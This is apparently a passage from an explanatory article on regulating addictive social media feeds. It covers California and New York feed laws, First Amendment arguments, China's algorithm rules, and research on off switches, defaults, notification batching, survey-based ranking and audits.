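The definition doesn't depend on compulsion, time spent or predicted engagement. A feed that used a girl's viewing history to choose ten short maths lessons and then stopped would count as an addictive feed, while an endless newest-first feed that played every video automatically would not. A definition based on personal data is easy to check, and regulators don't have to decide how much use is excessive, a problem critics have raised about the European proposal. But it doesn't reliably identify the feeds that keep people watching late into the night.

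| | California's SB 976 | New York's SAFE for Kids Act |
|---|---|---|
| Addictive feeds for under-18s | Only with a parent's consent | Only with a parent's consent |
| Notifications from midnight to 6 a.m. | Only with a parent's consent | Only with a parent's consent, if they concern an addictive feed |
| Notifications in school hours | Only with a parent's consent, from September to May | No rule |
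| Age checks | From 1 January 2027 | Required once the act takes effect |
| Legal position | Feed rule survived an appeal in September 2025; a judge blocked the notification limits in December 2024 | Takes effect 180 days after the attorney general issues final rules |

Under both laws, a parent's consent can restore the personalised feed. The teenager can't consent for herself. This fits the view that valid consent requires competence, though a 17-year-old may understand a feed better than her parents. New York bars platforms from offering a worse service or charging more because a parent has refused. Without that protection, a company could make refusal so unpleasant that most parents would give in.

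Until the end of 2026, California's feed rule applies only when a platform actually knows that a user is a minor. From January 2027, a platform must either reasonably determine that a user is an adult or get a parent's consent before showing them a feed covered by the rule. The change gives companies less reason to avoid learning their users' ages, but it also brings age checks for adults, as the proposed KIDS Act would. New York's attorney general published draft rules in September 2025, and New York's act will not bind platforms until 180 days after the final rules are published.

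Florida's law restricts accounts rather than how feeds are ranked. It bars children 13 and under from social media and requires parental consent at 14 and 15. A court lifted an injunction against the law in 2025, but the case continues, according to Orlando Weekly.

### Is ranking by predicted engagement speech?

The companies' case against the feed laws has four premises:

1. Choosing and arranging other people's speech is itself a form of speech.
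2. A platform does this when it ranks posts by predicted engagement.
3. A law against such ranking for minors therefore restricts speech.
4. The state can't justify the restriction.

The Supreme Court largely accepted the first premise in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, had challenged Florida and Texas laws that limited how platforms could remove or demote posts. The majority reasoned that platforms applying their own content standards are like newspaper editors, who express something through what they include and leave out. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts because they hadn't considered the full range of services the laws covered.

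The second premise is the most disputed. The majority in *Moody* expressly declined to rule on feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour, without regard to independent content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that the First Amendment might apply differently to an algorithm that simply shows each user whatever it predicts they will like. The states' best argument is that such a feed conveys no message. An editor leads with a famine to tell readers that it matters, while the feed may put a quarrel first only because the user will probably watch it.

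The companies can reply that no large platform runs a feed like that. X subtracts points for predicted reports, filters out some posts and gives copying a link 40 times the weight of a like. Someone at the company chose which responses count and by how much. The First Amendment protects tabloids even though they pick their front pages by what will sell.

The tabloid comparison shows that a commercial motive doesn't remove protection, but not that every calculation is expressive. A rule that demotes posts because they are cruel expresses a judgment about cruelty, while one that adds 0.004 points for each second of predicted viewing looks more like a way of selling advertisements. Real feeds mix both kinds of rule in one score, so a law that forbids all personalised ranking will probably restrict some expression, even if much of the ranking expresses nothing.

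On the third premise, the states point out that their laws don't remove any posts, and that a teenager can still search for anything, follow anyone and read posts in chronological order. The companies answer that nobody can read everything on a large platform, so removing recommendations puts most of it out of practical reach. They can also cite *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. The majority doubted that a state could require parents' permission before children receive protected speech.

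The fourth premise depends on which test a court applies. A law that targets speech because of its subject or message must pass strict scrutiny, which few laws survive because the state must show a compelling reason and use the least restrictive means. A content-neutral law must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The feed laws treat dieting videos and maths lessons alike, which favours the second, easier test.

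Courts have so far upheld some parts of SB 976 and blocked others. In December 2024, district judge Edward Davila blocked the limits on notifications, partly because other apps, such as those for sports news, could still wake a child at night. This is odd, since a rule about when notifications arrive interferes less with editorial choice than a rule about ranking. California could fix the flaw by extending the limits to more apps.

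In September 2025, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit left the feed rule in place but blocked a requirement to hide like counts by default. The court applied strict scrutiny to that requirement because it treated a like count as a particular kind of message. On the feed rule, it held that whether an algorithm is expressive depends on the facts about that algorithm, so NetChoice couldn't prove expressiveness for all its members at once. Google, Meta and TikTok brought their own suits in November 2025. The ruling gives each company a reason to disclose how its ranking works, because the company has to show what the ranking expresses.

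That evidence could hurt the company in other lawsuits. Section 230 covers information provided by someone else, so it may not protect a platform's recommendations if they are the platform's own speech. The Third Circuit adopted this reasoning in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a case about a ten-year-old girl who died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her. The court relied on *Moody* to let part of her mother's case proceed. Platforms can answer that a newspaper also speaks by choosing which readers' letters to print, and that Section 230 protects this kind of publishing of other people's words. Other courts have agreed with the platforms. But if the Third Circuit is right, a company that defeats a feed law by arguing that its recommendations are its own speech also becomes easier to sue over them.

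### China's rules on algorithms

China regulates recommendation algorithms directly, under national provisions that took effect on 1 March 2022. Article 8 forbids models that induce users to become addicted or to spend excessively. Article 17 requires platforms to offer either recommendations that aren't based on personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off. Users must also be able to choose or delete the tags the system uses to describe them. These rights cover adults as well as minors, unlike the protections in the American feed laws.

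The same provisions require companies to promote "mainstream values" and spread "positive energy". Companies whose services can influence public opinion or mobilise people must also register their algorithms with the government. American opponents of feed laws fear this combination because a government that can order a company to make its feed less absorbing may also use that power to control what people read. SB 976 does not require companies to promote particular content, and the First Amendment would forbid such a requirement.

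Regulators have relied heavily on registration and campaigns to enforce the rules. From November 2024 to February 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies ran a campaign that told platforms to correct problems including addictive recommendations and feeds that trap people in narrow interests. Fines under the 2022 provisions are only 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (up to about $14,000). The provisions also allow regulators to order a company to suspend updates to its service, which a large company has more reason to fear than the fines.

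Outsiders can't easily tell how far Article 8 has changed feeds. The Chinese video platform ran its campaign against late-night viewing in the spring of 2022, just as the rules took effect, but its app still relied on autoplay and endless scroll. Either regulators didn't regard this design as inducing addiction or they didn't act against it.

Article 8 would probably fare badly in an American court, because it doesn't define addiction or identify which models a company must avoid. Biedscheid rejected New Mexico's proposals on algorithms because they similarly lacked measurable standards. The off option is much easier to specify, and Meta's settlement with the states gives American teenagers a version of it.

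## Controls on engagement-shaping and whether they work

Under the settlement with the states, American teenagers on Instagram can turn off autoplay and choose a feed that isn't personalised. The effect depends on how many teenagers use these options and how the options affect those who do. Off switches are only one way to limit engagement-shaping, and the table compares five kinds of control.

| Control | What it changes | Main cost | How a platform can comply without effect |
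|---|---|---|---|
| Off switches and time limits | The user's own settings | Effort, because she has to find them and keep them on | Bury the switch, or let one tap dismiss the limit |
| Defaults | What happens to people who change nothing | Irritation for people who wanted the feature | Ask everyone to turn the feature back on at the next login |
| Ranking objective | What the recommender tries to achieve | The expense of surveys, and sometimes lower use | Pick a survey question whose answers track engagement |
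| Notification caps and quiet hours | How often the service prompts people | Late news of messages that matter | Send fewer but more insistent alerts, or hold them until the minute quiet hours end |
| Audits, data access and published experiments | What outsiders can check | Staff time, and risks to privacy and trade secrets | Report only short tests and average effects |

### Settings that few people touch

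Few people use the controls that affect their feeds, apart from following accounts. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report that on most platforms at most a few percent of users do. Their paper came out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. One platform raised participation as much as tenfold with measures such as showing the control beside every item, but participation had been so low that it was still small after the increase.

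Uptake of time limits was much higher in Allcott and colleagues' 2020 experiment on digital addiction, where researchers guided people through the setup and 89% of those offered the feature used it. Low uptake of a hidden setting, such as Instagram's Take a Break in its early years, is therefore poor evidence that people don't want help.

Even people who install a self-control app often prevent it from intervening. *Restoring Engagement in Digital Self-Control Tools Using Nudge Reconfiguration Prompts* describes an app that interrupts long scrolling sessions. Of 472 people who checked in with the app every day, 252 never saw an interruption, because they had turned the feature off or set its threshold higher than they ever reached.

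Strict limits are hard to keep, and milder ones may work just as well. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a German trial in which some people gave up their smartphones for a week and others cut their use by an hour a day. Both groups felt better than the comparison group, but four months later the benefits were larger and steadier among those who had only cut down. The trial relied on participants' own reports of their phone use, which tend to be inaccurate.

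Georgetown University draws a similar lesson from a digital-detox trial in which only a quarter of participants met the definition of success, yet 91% improved in wellbeing, attention or mental health. The 91% figure is less impressive than it looks, because 87.5% of people would improve on at least one of the three measures by chance if each were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others.

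Some designers want to replace on/off switches with finer controls. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, showed 19 people a mock-up of TikTok with sliders for how much their searches, their friends or their viewing should affect the feed. The participants wanted this influence, but interviews can't show whether they would still use the sliders a month later. Participants in the 2024 workshop hoped that people could one day tell an AI assistant in plain words what they want to see, but noted that those who rarely press a button may not write these requests either.

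### What a default can do

Many more people hide like counts when hiding them is the default. According to a 2021 internal Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues quote from a court case, 0.72% of people hid the counts when they had to opt in. When Meta hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden, almost 50 times the opt-in share, but about 65% turned them back on. People change a default when they dislike it enough and can easily find the setting.

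If turning a feature off saves 20 minutes a day for each person who does it, an off switch with 0.72% uptake would save the average user about nine seconds a day. Turning the feature off by default would save the average user seven minutes if 35% kept that setting. The seven-minute figure is probably too high, since people who leave a default alone may never have used the feature much. Even so, the difference is large enough to matter for Article 17 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act, which in most cases would require only a switch.

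A setting that reaches many people doesn't necessarily benefit them. In an internal Instagram study, hiding likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% and had no effect on general wellbeing. Before making a setting the default, a regulator needs evidence that it helps the people who have it.

### Fewer interruptions

Notification limits can help people without making them use their phones less. *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 237 smartphone owners in India. For two weeks, an app delivered each person's notifications as usual, in hourly batches, in three batches a day (at 9 a.m., 3 p.m. and 9 p.m.), or not at all.

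People who received their notifications in three batches a day were less inattentive and less stressed than a comparison group with normal delivery, averaging 2.42 against 2.81 on a seven-point stress scale. They also unlocked their phones about a third less often. People who received hourly batches felt they were interrupted less often but were otherwise almost no different from the comparison group. People who received no notifications concentrated no better than the comparison group and were more anxious, averaging 3.17 against 2.68 on a seven-point scale. This group and the three-batch group both worried more about missing something.

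The trial was small for the more than 20 outcomes it tested. Fitz and colleagues didn't adjust for multiple comparisons, so some of the differences may be due to chance, and another 108 people dropped out. The trial also lacked a reliable record of total phone use, and participants with batched notifications felt they overused their phones as much as the other participants did. In another randomised trial, with 205 people, a week without notifications changed neither screen time nor how often people checked their phones. In Facebook's year-long test, people who received fewer notifications ended up using the site more. Together, these results suggest that a cap on notifications should be judged by its effects on stress and attention as well as on use.

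The Indian trial batched notifications from every app on the phone. If ten apps each sent three batches a day on its own schedule, they could still interrupt someone 30 times a day. A rule for one platform can't prevent this, but the companies that make phone operating systems could.

### Asking people instead of counting clicks

A platform can change what its recommender optimizes for without changing its prompts or settings. One method is to ask a small random sample of users about a post they have just seen, train a model to predict everyone else's answers, and add the prediction to the ranking score.

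There is some reason to expect that the feeds people arrange for themselves will differ from feeds that maximise engagement. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults assigned more coins to high-quality news sources when asked what they preferred, but didn't engage with those sources more. The feeds they arranged for themselves resembled an engagement-maximising feed less than randomly ordered feeds did.

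Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop already used such surveys, although the Knight-Georgetown Institute describes their use across the industry as "far from pervasive". Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports a test with more than ten million users. Meta asked some viewers how well a video matched their interests, then ranked videos partly by how it predicted viewers would answer. High ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

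Users probably got videos they liked better, though Meta measured this partly with the same question it had trained the model to predict. People answered that question right after watching, when even someone who had planned to be asleep an hour earlier may rate a video highly. The change did not reduce use, but Meta was not trying to reduce it.

What the recommender learns from a survey depends on how the question is worded. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, describes another Meta survey, which asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had seen. Adding their answers to a model that predicted who would come back the next day raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. Answers about whether a video had been worth the viewer's time didn't improve the prediction.

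The company then raised the scores of videos with a predicted chance above 76% of a favourable answer, and lowered those below 38%. In a 14-day test, reported content fell by 1.36 percentage points and "not interested" feedback by 2.6 points. Sessions per user rose by 0.03 points, barely distinguishable from no change. Showing fewer unwanted videos benefits users, but a survey question about returning is close to a measure of engagement. A law that only required platforms to rank by survey answers would let a company choose this question. Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies can also try different wordings until one supports a change they already want to make.

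Researchers have tested other ranking objectives without the platforms' help. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) recruited 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer. For up to six months around the 2024 election, a browser extension either left their feeds unchanged or applied one of five new rankings. One ranking promoted posts that showed compassion and reasoning and demoted insults, and another added news from credible sources.

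Averaged over the five rankings, people spent 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The gap between how warmly they felt towards their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. They reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly in the groups whose rankings added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes.

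The result for X suggests that departing from a platform's own ranking doesn't always reduce use. It also shows that a ranking can serve a good purpose, such as reducing hostility, while making the feed a little less pleasant. None of the five rankings aimed to reduce overuse, and the extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. The extension also couldn't affect what creators post, which might change a lot if a whole platform adopted new rules.

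### Letting outsiders check

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year and to give approved researchers data for studying serious risks. An audit's usefulness depends on what the auditor has to check. An auditor who checks only whether a company wrote a risk assessment and followed its own procedures can pass a service that keeps thousands of people awake at night. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be less thorough.

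Data access has a different weakness because ordinary usage records can badly overstate a prompt's effect, as they did at LinkedIn. Researchers therefore also need the results of randomised tests, including those unfavourable to the company.

Platforms already run these tests, so publishing them would take far less work than running new ones. Much of the public evidence now comes from leaked documents and lawsuits, as the 2024 workshop paper's sources show. Companies that do cooperate with researchers set the terms. The Chinese video platform let academics analyse its late-night campaign but wouldn't tell them how much it had boosted the reminders.

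A regulator could require the largest platforms to register long tests of notifications, autoplay and ranking before they begin, as researchers do with clinical trials, and to publish aggregate results without releasing anyone's personal records. Registering a trial in advance makes it harder to hide a disappointing result.

### The reminder that kept people awake

The campaign against late-night viewing on the Chinese platform shows why even well-meant controls need this kind of test. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users whose feeds could include a boosted reminder with 100,000 whose feeds could not. The campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022, and the researchers followed both groups for eight more weeks.

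The boost was a tiny intervention, adding at most one reminder for each user to a feed that typically contains about 400 videos a day. In the treatment group, 18.5% of users received a reminder, compared with 2.3% in the other group, so the 14.75% rise in late-night use is an average over many people who never saw one. Luo and colleagues estimate that, among users who received a reminder because of the boost, late-night use rose by 93% and total use by 13.5%.

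Late-night use was still between 3.6% and 6.9% higher during the eight weeks after the campaign. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks before the difference faded. Use didn't change among people who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., and neither did viewing of live streams, which the boosted ranking didn't cover.

Luo and colleagues attribute the lasting effect to what the recommender learned. Before the campaign, it rarely showed celebrity videos to some people who would have enjoyed them, so it received few reactions that could correct its estimate. They call this an "inaction zone", in which the evidence is too weak to trigger an update. The reminders produced new reactions, and the system kept using them after the boost ended.

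The feeds changed in a way that fits this account. Over the next eight weeks, games' share of recommendations rose by 3.9% and anime's by 2.5%, while books' share fell by 2.4% and cars' by 1.8%. The biggest gains were in categories that celebrity fans had already tended to see. People also became more likely to watch what the app showed them, but this increase was spread across categories. If the reminders had worked only as advertisements for celebrities, the increase should have been concentrated in categories related to celebrities.

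Random assignment gives strong evidence that the campaign increased use. The analysis overstates its precision by treating each person's eight days as separate observations, but the main effects are large enough to remain after a correction. The evidence about the cause is weaker because the researchers saw the feeds but not the model behind them. Celebrity videos gained only 0.6% in share after the campaign, much less than games did. If people watch more games at night, staying up later could explain part of the shift. Habit could also have kept people up, as it kept use low after the payments stopped in the 2020 experiment. Luo and colleagues expected the largest change among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. Their estimates point in that direction but are too imprecise to separate the groups.

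They also had no data on sleep or regret, so the study can't show whether people were glad to be awake.

Reminders, caps and "see less" buttons change what people do, and recommenders then use that behavior as evidence of what people like. A platform could test how this affects a reminder about late-night use by randomly splitting the people who receive it into two groups and leaving one group's reactions out of the training data. If late-night use stayed high only in the group whose reactions were included, the recommender's learning would be responsible. If celebrities deliver the reminder, a third group could receive the same advice as plain text to show how much of the effect comes from the celebrities. The study should follow all three groups long after the reminders stop.

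### Auditing one notification

Suppose a social network runs a two-week randomised test of a daily 9 p.m. notification that says, "You have posts you haven't seen." The notification raises average weekly sessions from 10.0 to 10.3, or 3%. That is much more than most changes achieve, and the company wants to launch it. An assessor should ask for five more measurements. The results in the table are invented.

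| What to measure | How | A result that could reverse the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run use | Keep both groups apart for six months | Sessions average 9.9 with the notification and 10.0 without |
| Muting | Count people who switch off all notifications or delete the app | An extra 4% have muted the app |
| Regret | Ask a random sample the next day whether they are glad they opened it | The share who are glad falls from 80% to 77% |
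| Vulnerable users | Report minors, heavy night-time users and people trying to cut down separately | 5% of users account for most of the increase |
| Spillover | Assign clusters of friends together, and measure people who got no notification | Friends come back more often too, many of them late at night |

Muting can produce the long-run fall by itself. After six months, the novelty has worn off, and people who still receive notifications average 10.1 sessions. The extra 4% who muted the app have dropped from 10 sessions to 6, so the overall average is 0.96 × 10.1 + 0.04 × 6, or about 9.9. The assessor must count people who deleted the app as having zero sessions, because otherwise the notification would look better the more people it drove away.

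The fall in satisfaction, though small, changes what the original 3% rise in weekly sessions means. Without the notification, people are glad about 8.0 of their 10.0 weekly sessions. With it, they are glad about 77% of 10.3, or 7.9, and the number they aren't glad about rises from 2.0 to 2.4. Sessions that people would rather not have made therefore increase by slightly more than total sessions do.

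Averages can also hide who is affected. If 95% of users gain 0.1 sessions a week and the other 5% gain 4.1, the average gain is still 0.3. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms often see large differences between countries, age groups, and light and heavy users. If the 5% are people who already struggle to sleep, few assessors would approve sending them the notification, regardless of its effect on everyone else.

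Spillover between test groups can distort the measured effect of a notification. Suppose users who receive it average 10.3 sessions a week and the comparison group averages 10, but replies from notified users account for 0.2 of the comparison group's sessions. Without the test, the comparison group would have averaged 9.8, so the notification's effect on its recipients is 0.5 sessions a week, not the measured 0.3. A shared recommender can also distort the measurement, because reactions from one group help train the model that serves the other.

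The results of some tests have reversed over time. Facebook removed several quality signals, including its penalty for clickbait, from the ranking of a random group of users. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy, and watch time fell by 0.5% in three weeks. Within three months, it had risen above the comparison group's. If the companies had relied on the early engagement results, Facebook would have dropped the clickbait penalty and YouTube would have stopped demoting trashy videos.

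The verdict on the notification could become favourable again if the regret survey showed that people with an unread message from a friend were glad to hear about it, while people with only unseen posts were not. The company could then send it only to the first group. The assessor should decide beforehand which results would rule out the change, or the company can argue afterwards for whichever measure came out best.

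Wellbeing is harder to include. According to the 2024 workshop paper, ranking changes typically move broad measures of it by less than 0.05 standard deviations. A test needs about 6,300 survey answers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05, and about 157,000 for an effect of 0.01. A small trial that finds no harm is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

### Objections to controls

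Limits that users set for themselves aren't paternalistic, but controls they can't change are somewhat open to that criticism. In the Indian trial, people couldn't change the app's settings, and Fitz and colleagues suspect that this contributed to anxiety among those who got no notifications. But the researchers also imposed the schedule that delivered notifications in three daily batches, and it did more good than letting people silence their own phones had done in an earlier study. Starting everyone on a helpful schedule that they can change keeps most of the benefit without forcing anyone.

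Cost is a better objection for small firms. If an audit costs €200,000, a service with 100 million users pays a fifth of a cent per user, while one with 50,000 users pays €4. The smaller service may also have too few users for the audit to detect the relevant effects. These are good reasons to require long experiments only from the largest platforms. An off switch or quiet hours cost little to build, so it is reasonable to require small firms to offer them.

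Controls can also deprive people of recommendations they value. Twitter kept some users on a chronological feed from 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Users may have welcomed some of that reduction, but a chronological feed can also show them worse posts. Cunningham and colleagues note that the chronological feed in the 2020 election experiment raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. This is partly because ranked feeds also filter for quality. A platform can keep those filters in a chronological feed, or keep personalised ranking and give it a better objective, so this is mainly an argument against removing ranking altogether.

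Age checks create the most difficult trade-off, because a rule that protects only minors means checking adults' ages too. A platform can avoid these checks by giving everyone the same protection when this would barely inconvenience adults. Pausing notifications overnight by default would protect a 14-year-old without asking anyone's age. An adult who works nights could turn them back on in a few seconds, but so could the 14-year-old. A limit that only a parent can lift does require an age check, and legislators should have evidence that the stricter limit helps minors enough to justify collecting that information from everyone.
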